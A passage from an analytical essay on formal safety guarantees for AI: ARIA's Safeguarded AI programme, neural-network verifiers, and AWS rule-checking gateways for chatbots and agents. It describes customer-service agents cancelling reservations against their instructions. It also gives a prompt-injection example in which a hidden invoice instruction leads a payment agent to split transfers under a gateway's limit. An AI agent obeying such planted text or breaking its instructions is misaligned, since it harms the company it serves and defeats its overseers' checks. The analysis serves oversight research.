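| 4 | proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws | logic, with neural networks defining some concepts | fuzzing from outside |
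| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | written by AI in parts, all audited by people | fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | hand-written and comprehensive | a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | the same, starting where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known measure of what remains uncovered |
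| 9 | | | a sound upper bound on the chance of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at Levels 8, 9 and 10 give what Dalrymple and colleagues call strong guarantees. The step from Level 7 to Level 8 matters because a Level 7 search that has found nothing after a week does not show how much is left to search. Infer and Coverity's tool would not qualify either, since neither comes with a measure of the errors it misses.

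The definition of guaranteed-safe AI is more lenient than this, because it also admits an "asymptotic guarantee", such as an estimate of the risk that would converge on a correct upper bound with unlimited computing time. That is close to Levels 6 and 7. So a system can count as guaranteed safe without a strong guarantee, and if its developers stop the computation early, the risk estimate may still be too low.

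The definition allows much weaker versions of the other two components. The world model can be machine-learned, and one system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser one of society. The specification can be very limited. Dalrymple and colleagues said the easy early targets include a login system that nobody can enter without credentials and AI chips that work only in one place or have a remote off switch. They thought such partial successes would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals proved infeasible.

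The verifier for the town's grid would reach Level 10, because the proof is a few lines of arithmetic, but the world model and specification would be at about Level 3. Because the specification covers only the battery, the gatekeeper would let through a plan that doubled everyone's electricity bill.

Of the four ways to weaken a guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues accept a narrower property and reliance on assumptions, but they mostly refuse to let the verifier miss errors. Jackson and Wing accepted all three in 1996, but the stakes are higher for guaranteed-safe AI, and Xie and colleagues' reasoning favours soundness when the stakes are higher.

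### The dispute over feasibility

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to these claims in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, which about a million developers use to test Python programs.

One objection is that neural networks have too many weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for verification tools to handle usefully. Even a small language model has a few billion. Treating the arithmetic as exact doesn't help, because computers round their results. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers, so a proof about exact numbers may not be true of the real network.

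A gatekeeper avoids this problem because it checks the AI's output, not its weights. Better provers would not remove the need for a gatekeeper, because someone would still have to say which theorem about billions of weights amounts to safety. Some neural networks must act too quickly for each action to be proved safe separately. For these, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) favours certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The town has a simple one. While power output is between 30 and 45 megawatts, the backup controller can rescue the town if the battery holds at least 45 minus the output. After an hour at 35, the battery must hold 10 but might hold only 5, which would break the rule. A controller that always follows this rule is safe, however it makes its decisions.

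Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that the three components only move the problem, because developers must then convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time listing possible dangers and asking directly why each would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply for the town, where an engineer can look up whether demand has ever exceeded 60 megawatts. They also argued that an AI able to carry out a dangerous plan reliably must be able to predict its effects, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker because an attacker needs to understand only one way of causing a blackout, whereas the gatekeeper's model has to cover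 them all, and people have to be able to trust it.

The two sides are furthest apart on biology. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to require a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds said was asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much easier target, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires only a list of those pathogens, but the machine would still make a dangerous virus that nobody had listed. A list of approved sequences would prevent that, but it would also stop biologists from making harmless new ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies in full to that proposal.

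Specifications are just as difficult. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose roughly that an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than some default and a different action would have left them better off. Suppose the town's controller must cut off one of two streets to avoid a total blackout. The residents of the street it cuts off lose power they would normally have, and would have kept it if the controller had chosen the other street. Either choice therefore harms somebody, so a rule against causing harm would forbid both and allow the blackout. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one street against the other, because a proof can't settle that. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying their definition in a realistic world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

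They also use a chatbot to show how hard specification can be. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the recipient. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable system may then satisfy the measure and still do harm. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have conceded that the approach suits chatbots poorly and is a better fit for grids and supply chains, which engineers already know how to model. This is a large concession because many of the most widely used AI systems are chatbots.

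Critics have also asked how anyone can know that a proof describes the real machine. If a worn valve lets the town's station raise its output by only 5 megawatts an hour, the plan that the gatekeeper accepted can end in a blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in their hardware. Ammann lists matching proofs to real systems among the problems that still need work.

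### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The main attempt to build such a system came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The Next Web (2024) reported in April that ARIA would put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. By its end, the programme was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion. At that level, a 1 per cent saving would be worth £70 million a year, more than ARIA's funding for the whole programme.

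A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, divides the original plan into three parts. The first would build a language for world models and specifications, and a checker for proofs. The second would use frontier AI to help experts write the models and to train the autonomous systems. The third would use an AI system with a gatekeeper in a critical setting. ARIA wrote on its *Safeguarded AI* page in late 2024 that success depended on showing that the gatekeeper worked in a safety-critical domain. It set aside £5.4 million for a first phase of applications, in which teams would gather requirements and data.

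The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that rival companies or countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. ARIA hoped that a working example would help build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through gatekeepers.

ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million for the machine-learning part of the programme. Proposals were due by 1 October 2025, and the work was to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027 (ARIA, 2025).

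### The change of course

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and they did. He has since been proved right about proof writing, where Claude and Google's agents have produced millions of lines.

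The money went to the tools instead, and Dalrymple widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware as well. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a barrier that filters traffic between a network and the internet. Connections in power grids and water systems that once ran over dedicated wires now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He pointed to DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that the idea could work.

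Dalrymple also expected the tools to help train AI, because a proof, which must cover every case, is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. This is true only if the specification is complete. The sorting program that returned an empty list had a valid proof because its specification was incomplete.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications in physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of using AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in June 2026, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Presumably customers would have found a gatekeeper more attractive if they could not get such AI any other way. Projects from the first phase continued, including one by the start-up HASH, which had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical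 supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

Ammann, who had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, set out the revised plan in May 2026. She judged that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and shifted the focus to making society more resilient against AI-enabled attacks. The plan started with cybersecurity and might extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improved. Some of these systems might use a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, as in the town.

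ARIA also published a call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026. It invited "Blue Teams" to build and verify important software components in eight-week sprints, and a "Red Team" to attack what they produce in each sprint. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each Blue Team and £2 million to £3 million for the Red Team. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about the call, puts the total at £20 million. If that includes the Red Team, it would pay for about five to seven Blue Teams.

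The first deadline was 1 July. ARIA then opened a rolling call for more Blue Teams, with a cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page for that round. In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still listed the successful first-round teams as due to be announced "in the coming months", so there were no attacks on their software to report.

### Whether this is dilution

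ARIA has changed what the proofs cover but has not lowered its standard of proof. It asks the Blue Teams for machine-checked proofs of key security properties under clearly stated assumptions, which would satisfy Level 9 of the verifier scale.

| Plan | What the proof would cover |
|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | powerful AI systems and the hardware they run on |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | an AI system's effects, relative to a world model |
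| ARIA, 2024 | an AI system's actions in one critical domain |
| ARIA, 2026 | the security of software that AI helps to build |

The latest version doesn't limit what an AI does with access it has been given. For example, a firewall might be proved to block every message to a power station's network unless the sender holds a valid key. This would keep out a hostile AI that attacks over the internet through the connection the firewall guards. But the AI that runs the power station needs a key to do its job, so the firewall would let its commands through even if they emptied the station's battery.

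This is closer to what happened with Astrée than with Infer. Astrée's developers kept soundness by restricting the programs it could analyse, and its proofs showed that an aircraft's software had no run-time errors, not that the aircraft would fly safely. ARIA has likewise kept the proof and chosen a subject that suits it. It is fair to say that the programme has diluted its claims about AI, but not its proofs.

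The causes were different, though. RacerD's developers gave up on proof because the engineers who would use the tool wanted something else. ARIA changed course because AI advanced faster than it had planned for and because governments seemed unlikely to agree in time. No grid operator had tried ARIA's gatekeeper and found it too slow or too cautious. ARIA's decision is therefore only weak evidence that strong guarantees for AI systems cannot work or that users would reject them.

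There is also a case that ARIA has only postponed its work on physical systems. Tegmark and Omohundro recommended computer security as an early target in 2023, Ammann still hopes to verify physical systems later, and the same tools would serve both. But the programme ends in 2027, and a team working on firewalls does not have to solve the hardest parts of a gatekeeper for a power grid, which are building a trustworthy model of demand and agreeing on a rule about whom to cut off.

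Ammann does foresee a weaker kind of proof in one area, scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy. She suggests that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent epidemic model can still predict the wrong number of deaths.

The cancelled phase would also have tested how operators respond to false alarms, which no proof can establish. In the town, each unnecessary rejection wastes some fuel. A grid operator who can bypass the gatekeeper may tolerate false alarms only up to a limit, as Coverity's customers did, and ARIA no longer plans the trials that might have found that limit.

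## Weakened formal checks on AI systems, and whether wider use requires them

ARIA has dropped its plan to test a gatekeeper on a power grid, but researchers and companies already apply narrower formal checks to AI. Some prove a fact about a neural network, while others compare a chatbot's answer with a company's rules or decide whether an AI agent may make a payment. Each check depends on at least one step that nobody has proved.

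### Neural-network verifiers

The property researchers most often prove about a neural network is local robustness, which means that the network still gives a picture the same label when each pixel changes by no more than a set amount. There are too many possible altered pictures to test them all, so verifiers calculate bounds, much as Astrée does for C programs.

The toy network below has one input, x, the change in a picture's brightness, which lies between −1 and 1. Each of its two units leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Suppose the label changes only if the output y exceeds 1.5.

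```
p = max(0, x)
q = max(0, -x)
y = p + q
```

With separate intervals, p and q can each be anything from 0 to 1, so y might be as high as 2 and the proof fails. This is a false alarm, because p and q are never positive at the same time. One remedy is to express the bounds in terms of x. Between −1 and 1, p is at most (1 + x)/2 and q is at most (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1. Another is to split the problem into x ≥ 0, where q is 0, and x ≤ 0, where p is 0. In both cases y is at most 1. The leading tools start with the first remedy and split only where its bounds are too loose, since a network with 1,000 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases.

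*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. In the main part of the contest, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That rate slightly overstates the tool's ability, because 1,080 of the problems involved classifying sentences with tiny networks of about 4,000 weights.

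The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million, and the largest was an image classifier. One set of problems used transformers, the design behind today's language models, but its makers had shrunk them to at most 76,000 weights because transformers are so hard to verify. Language models are far larger, and it is unclear what would count as a slight change to a conversation.

A robustness proof covers only images close to one picture, so it does not cover new pictures that the camera takes later. The range it covers can also be very small. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, so the guarantee does not cover a move of a centimetre or a patch of fog.

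Verifiers also tend to assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke the specification by a small tolerance, so judges could count both tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Ladner and colleagues tightened this rule in 2026, but eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying one. Most of these results came from an unfinished tool, though the winner had one too. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does, but until then users have to trust the verifier itself.

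### Checking a chatbot's answers against a handbook

Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sells a formal check on what language models tell people. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release in August of that year. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, a customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook. Language models turn it into variables and logical rules, which the customer reviews. One rule might be:

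```
if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12
then eligibleForParentalLeave
```

Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' service asks the company's chatbot about parental leave, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible. Several language models independently translate the question and answer into values for the variables: full-time is true, tenure is 18 and eligible is true. If enough of the translations agree, a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) compares these values with the rules. Here the answer follows from the rule, so the result is "valid".

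Now suppose the employee has been there only six months and the chatbot gives the same answer. The solver returns "satisfiable" rather than "invalid", meaning the answer could be true or false, because the rule makes some employees eligible without excluding the rest. To catch the mistake, the customer has to add a rule that nobody else is eligible.

Once both rules are in place, a bad translation can do more damage. If an employee mentions two years of service and the models record 2 months instead of 24, the solver will confirm a wrong refusal. To prevent this, AWS advises customers to describe each variable in detail, including its units.

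The solver reasons correctly in all of these cases. AWS acknowledges that the translation may contain errors, so it compares translations from several models, though this cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share. A customer can require closer agreement between the translations, which lets fewer bad ones through but leaves more answers unresolved.

A "valid" result also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is fake, the claim may pass. The checks do not block anything themselves, so the customer's software must handle the result.

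AWS reports "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses, but a checker that accepted every answer would detect all the correct ones. AWS does not report the share of wrong answers that pass, which matters more to anyone who relies on the result.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) offers some independent evidence about translation. It describes a system that turns ordinary sentences into temporal logic, which expresses the order of events, such as "check the customer's identity before sending money". Before testing it, the researchers removed 48 per cent of the data in the standard tests because the sentences were ambiguous or the data inconsistent. On the two most strictly filtered sets, the system was right 96.4 and 100 per cent of the time. Models can evidently translate a sentence well if it has one clear meaning, but a better model cannot recover a meaning that the writer never settled. With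 real traffic law, the main obstacle was vocabulary, because the logic's basic statements did not match the concepts in the law.

### A gateway for a payment agent

An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things like book a flight or send a payment. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable reservations even though their written instructions forbid it. The tool carries out any call in the right format, so the cancellation succeeds and nobody sees an error.

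The obvious remedy is to check each call before the tool receives it. AWS made such a check generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how it works. An administrator describes in ordinary language what the agent may do, and a language model drafts rules in Cedar, a permissions language. One automatic check of these rules confirms that they mention only tools and inputs that exist. Another turns the rules into formulas and looks for logical mistakes, such as a rule that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier.

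When the agent runs, every call goes through a gateway, which refuses it unless some rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between calls. This limits what the rules can express, but it keeps decisions fast and makes the rules easy to analyse. Jackson and Wing recommended this tradeoff for specification languages in 1996.

The rule below, shortened from one of AWS's examples, lets a company's agent transfer any amount under $10,000.

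```
permit (principal, action == Action::"transfer_funds", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 10000 };
```

Suppose a thief hides an instruction to the agent in the text of an invoice, and the agent obeys it.

| The agent's call | Gateway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $27,000 to the thief's account | refuses | the company loses nothing |
| $9,000 to the thief's account, three times | allows | the thief gets $27,000 |
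| $12,000 to a regular supplier for goods delivered | refuses | a genuine bill goes unpaid |

The gateway applies the rule correctly every time. It is a gatekeeper without a world model, because it compares numbers in the call with numbers in the rule and does not predict the payment's effects.

The company could stop the thief by adding a list of approved accounts, but it could not add a daily limit in the same way. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only details of an action that a rule can use are the inputs of the current call, so the payment tool would have to keep the running total itself. Other researchers have designed languages without this restriction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one whose rules can depend on how earlier actions led to the current action, even when several agents took them.

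Even with approved accounts and a daily limit, the agent might pay a regular supplier for goods that never arrived. A rule against this can work only if somebody or something reports whether the goods arrived. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that formally verifies the code of each policy, but in which a language model fills in such facts from the agent's data. If the model wrongly records a delivery, the verified code approves the payment.

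The rules can also differ from what the administrator meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" but a rule that permits only refunds below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A check for logical mistakes would not flag this rule, because it refers to a real tool and is neither always true nor always false. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that rules that decide consistently are not necessarily correct or complete.

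In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), who work for Sondera, a company with a product in this field, tried this approach on a larger policy. Their system translated an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Automatic tools checked the form of the new rules, but only a language model checked their meaning.

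Mondl and colleagues then applied the rules to recordings of agents at work. Where the earlier researchers' safeguards were already in place, the new rules blocked all 32 runs in which an agent under attack tried to change a record, and 85 of the 86 in which an agent doing an ordinary task tried to. Two of the most common reasons were that the agent had not asked for confirmation and had not restated the patient's identity. A live agent could have corrected both and tried again, which a recording cannot show. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced and did not test whether agents could still do their jobs. Mondl and colleagues report that when rules are too strict, developers tend to switch the protection off entirely.

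### The argument from past adoption

A sceptic could argue from the history of software checks that guaranteed-safe AI would spread only in a weakened form. The checks that became common required little work from each user, because they tested for properties that every program should have, such as never dereferencing a null pointer. But what counts as harm differs between a hospital and a bank, so each operator would have to write its own specification. Few would do so, the argument goes, and the checks that spread would cover something more generic than harm.

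The premise about effort is only roughly true. Infer's users wrote no specifications, but TypeScript's users write types, and Rust's users often have to rearrange a program before the compiler accepts it. Those programmers soon benefited, for example from better editors or fewer crashes. ESC/Java's users also put in effort, but many felt they got too little for it. So a check can apparently demand a fair amount of work if the person doing it soon benefits. This could be a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because the operator pays for a safety specification, while much of the benefit may go to other people or go unnoticed because it consists of preventing an accident.

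The premise about shared properties is too strong. Microsoft's rules for drivers applied only to drivers, and the specification of a cryptographic algorithm applies only to that algorithm. As with null pointers, one group wrote the specification and many others used it. The same could be done for many properties that are narrower than a property of all programs but broader than a property of one hospital.

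Electricity is a good example. Ladner and colleagues' contest includes a set of problems on neural networks that predict how to run a power system. The verifier checks whether a network's answers could seriously violate four kinds of limit: the balance of power at each junction, the load on each line, the output of each generator, and the voltage. Every grid has such limits, so the industry could write most of this specification once and leave each operator to fill in the numbers. Operators would still decide locally which street to cut off in an emergency.

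Language models also make it easier to write a separate specification for each setting. AWS's products, for example, generate one from a handbook or a few sentences, and people then review the rules instead of writing them. AWS links each rule to the sentences it came from, to help a manager who knows the handbook but no logic check it. Reviewing still takes time, and a reviewer can easily overlook a missing rule, such as the one about employees who don't qualify for leave. This approach also doesn't help where people cannot agree on precise rules. AWS says that automated reasoning isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement.

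With these corrections, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that checks on AI will probably spread first where many operators can share a specification, and that such a specification will usually leave out part of what people mean by harm. The history doesn't show that the checks must also miss some of the errors they look for. Rust and most type systems aim to catch every such error, as does Cedar, which applies its rules exactly.

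### Whether verified systems could compete

Hatfield-Dodds has another reason to doubt that strong guarantees would cover most AI. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but doesn't expect that software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Companies would keep using unverified neural networks for those tasks, and somebody would still have to deal with the risks. Restricting AI to tools that only answer questions wouldn't help for long either, because anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts it for the next step, carries out the answer automatically and repeats.

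This is a serious objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace most neural networks with ordinary code, but less of a problem for a gatekeeper, which leaves the network in place. A guarantee can still reduce performance, though. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify on small photographs in ten categories, with pixel brightness running from 0 to 255.

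| Change allowed per pixel | Labels correct | Labels correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| up to 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The wider guarantee lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. Few customers would accept that for sorting photographs, but they might accept it in a component where a wrong label could kill someone and the system can hand doubtful cases to a person.

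Systems with a gatekeeper also make some decisions that formal checks don't cover. The payment agent needs machine learning to read invoices, and a rule can limit what the agent pays but can't verify that an invoice is genuine. Nobody has measured how much of AI's economic value depends on such judgements. If most of it does, gatekeepers could be common and still leave most decisions unverified.

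### What could carry stronger guarantees further

Proofs have become much easier to produce, as the 180 million lines written for open-source libraries show, and AI is making verifiers easier to build as well. Two people had Claude write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the neural-network contest, over two months. It solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner and recorded no wrong answers. One of the two, Stanley Bak, is a specialist who also helps to organise the contest, so this does not show that a beginner could do the same. Easier proofs and verifiers also help only once someone has decided what to prove.

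A strong proof takes less effort per user when many people reuse the proven software, as they do with the verified cryptography in browsers. The same is true of Cedar, which Mondl and colleagues chose partly because the language is formally verified. Every company that writes rules in Cedar benefits from that work, but the proof doesn't cover the rules themselves, which get only the company's own review.

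A law can make companies verify their systems despite the effort and the competitive disadvantage, because nobody may then sell the unverified alternative. This is most likely to happen in aviation. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, already applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions. According to its notice, it has also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

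Certification appears to create demand for formal checks. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, gave the verification contest networks that predict how long a part will last. The company said that developers of safety-critical functions must satisfy the certification authorities, and that assessing whether a network is correct and robust is a crucial step. These networks had at most 262,000 weights.

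But a duty to show that a system is trustworthy doesn't require a mathematical proof, and developers may be able to meet it with tests. The rules also start with the easier cases. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves generative AI for later. EASA has proposed extending its guidance, though not yet its rules, to advanced automation, where no person may be present. For now, the law would mostly require assurance for the kinds of system that verifiers can already handle, and would not cover an airline's chatbot.

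Ammann accepts that each application of guaranteed-safe AI may be narrow, but argues that many of them together could reach a large part of the economy. The method for producing them does have to be general. If AI helps experts build a world model for one supply chain, it can help with the next, and the same language and checker serve both. There is some support for this in software, where Microsoft used one engine to check more than 200 rules on thousands of drivers.

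Narrow guarantees do not automatically combine into a broader one, however. Suppose the town's power station has a gatekeeper whose safety proof assumes that demand is at most 60 megawatts. A company that charges electric cars has another gatekeeper, which guarantees that every car is ready by morning. One night the town is using 55 megawatts, and the second gatekeeper approves a plan to charge all the cars at once, which takes another 15. Demand reaches 70, so the power station's proof no longer applies, although both gatekeepers worked as designed. Somebody has to check that each system's assumptions allow for what the others do. Jackson and Wing left much the same problem open in 1996, and it gets harder as the number of applications grows.

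### The tools that people forget

The argument from past adoption also rests on selective evidence. People usually cite type systems, Infer and Rust because these succeeded, and leave out the failures.

| | Spread widely | Stayed rare or fell out of use |
|---|---|---|
| Partial check | TypeScript, Coverity's tool, Infer, Rust | ESC/Java, Cyclone, Flow, Static Driver Verifier |
| Full proof of behaviour | verified cryptography | seL4, CompCert |

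Plenty of partial checks failed, so a modest goal is clearly not enough. Verified cryptography shows that it isn't always necessary either.

Looking only at successes can reverse the conclusion. Suppose developers build 200 partial checkers and five fully verified components, and ten of the checkers and one of the components become common. The verified components succeeded more often, at 20 per cent against 5 per cent, but someone who studied only the successes would find ten partial checkers and one verified component, and conclude that partial checkers do better. These numbers are invented because nobody has counted the attempts, and tools that fail early often leave no publication. A proper test would list every verification project that began in a given year, partial or full, and follow them all for ten years.

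The same caution applies to the AI checks above. AWS sells two of them, which shows that it expects demand, but it has not published how many customers use them, how many rules those customers write or how often they switch the checks off.

### Evidence that would favour each side

AI has suddenly made proofs much easier to produce, so the next few years should show whether the effort of proving was the main obstacle. If it was, strong guarantees should begin to appear for software with no ready-made specification, such as payroll systems. If the main obstacle was writing specifications, AI will mainly produce more proofs of generic properties. Anthropic and Theorem's project suggests the obstacle was specifications, since it mainly ruled out crashes, but it started from fuzz tests and so was always likely to end up with that property.

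AWS could supply better evidence from its own records. If most customers' policies contain little beyond spending limits and lists of permitted tools, people are adopting only the generic part of safety. If a large share of customers switch enforcement off after a few weeks, that would support the same conclusion and suggest that even narrow rules raise too many false alarms.

The most persuasive result on the other side would be a gatekeeper with an explicit world model that a grid or factory operator kept using for a year or more, even after it had rejected plans that later turned out to be safe. Ammann's argument also implies that the tenth application should need far less expert time than the first, even in a different industry. If each new world model takes as long to build as the last, narrow applications will remain few. In aviation, the question is whether regulators will ever require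 a proof about an AI system's effects or will continue to accept tests.

An inexpensive experiment could help resolve the dispute about specifications now. Two teams would separately turn the same payment policy into Cedar rules, and Cedar's existing analysis tools would show whether either set permits requests that the other refuses. If careful teams usually produced equivalent rules, translating policies into formal rules would be a smaller obstacle than it looks. If they often disagreed about which payments to allow, a correct proof about either version would provide much less assurance.

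## How much safety a partial guarantee keeps

Even a correct proof about a well-chosen specification leaves in place every flaw that the specification doesn't cover. The danger from those flaws depends largely on whether accidents or attackers will trigger them.

### Two checkers that each remove 70 flaws

Suppose a program has 70 memory errors and 30 other flaws. A checker that is sound for memory safety removes all the memory errors and leaves the other 30 flaws. A broader checker that can miss errors removes 70 per cent of each kind, which also leaves 30 flaws, made up of 21 memory errors and 9 others.

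If harm comes only from random accidents, and every flaw is equally likely to cause one, both checkers reduce the risk by 70 per cent. But if a memory error did twice as much harm as any other flaw, the sound checker would reduce the expected harm by 82 per cent and the broad one still by 70.

An attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and an attacker finds each with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker misses all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the chance of a breach is over 99.9 per cent. If a checker removes 70 flaws, the chance that the attacker misses the other 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so the chance of a breach is still about 96 per cent. The checker would have to remove 94 of the 100 flaws to bring the chance of a breach below half.

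Against less skilful attackers, the same checkers do much better.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Breach with 100 flaws | Breach with 30 flaws | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 3.0% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 26% | 59% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% | 4% |

A partial check protects against an attacker with few resources almost as well as against accidents. But AI is making flaws easier to find, which moves every program down the table. Claude, for example, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

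### A proved boundary around the faulty part

The two checkers differ more when a program has internal boundaries. Suppose nine in ten of the flaws of each kind are in the image decoder, and an attacker who controls only the decoder gains nothing of value. A proved boundary stops the decoder from affecting the rest of the program, much as seL4 kept the helicopter's camera software away from its flight controls. Of the 30 remaining flaws, 27 are behind the boundary and 3 are outside it, so the chance of a serious breach falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent.

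That figure applies when a separate, verified kernel enforces the boundary. The programming language can instead keep two parts of one program apart, which takes fewer resources. But a memory error in one part can overwrite data in the other, so this boundary works only if no memory errors remain. The sound checker has removed all of them, while the broad checker has left 21, each of which can breach the boundary.

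| Check | No boundary | Boundary within the program | Boundary enforced by a kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 65% |
| sound for memory safety | 96% | 27% | 27% |
| broad, can miss errors | 96% | 90% | 27% |

A narrow property can be worth more than the share of flaws it prevents would suggest, because other protections can rely on it. A kernel boundary with no checker also does better here than either checker without a boundary.

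These numbers are invented, and they assume that the decoder has nothing worth stealing and that whatever crosses the boundary is harmless. The decoder has to pass pictures to the rest of the program, which must check them before using them. Somebody also has to set the boundary up correctly, and if there is a 5 per cent chance that they got it wrong, the chance of a serious breach rises from 27 to about 31 per cent.

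### A world model that is sometimes wrong

A guarantee about an AI system's effects is also limited because it applies only while the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If a verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

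In the example of the town's power station, each step is an hour. If ε is 0.001, the bound over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.37. The proof offers no protection for the other 63 per cent, but the chance of a blackout may be lower than that, because leaving the model's range doesn't always cause one. For example, demand might reach 61 megawatts, outside the range, while the battery is full, and nobody would notice.

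Shortening the horizon to one day raises the bound to 0.98 and makes the proof shorter and easier to produce. But 42 one-day approvals in a row cover the same six weeks, and the bound over that period is again about 0.37 unless something improves at each renewal. If engineers check the model against the latest measurements every day and correct it, and this lowers ε to 0.0001, the bound for 1,000 hours rises to 0.90.

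If a run-time monitor detects 95 per cent of the model's errors in time for the backup controller to prevent harm, only one in 20 can still cause harm. With ε at 0.001, this raises the bound for 1,000 hours from 0.37 to 0.95. Adding the daily corrections raises it above 0.99.

The formula also requires that the chance of an error in each hour, given that the model has been right so far, is at most ε. Otherwise the result can be very different. If the model is certain to fail in exactly one of the 1,000 hours, each equally likely, the chance of failure in any given hour is 0.001, but the model is sure to fail. If instead there is a 0.001 chance that the model was wrong from the start, and otherwise it is always right, it is right for all 1,000 hours with probability 0.999, and a shorter horizon makes no difference.

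A small ε measured over years of ordinary evenings is weak evidence of safety during an attack. Someone who takes over the town's car chargers can choose when to push demand outside the model's range, and will choose an hour when the battery is low.

### Claude's actions on real websites

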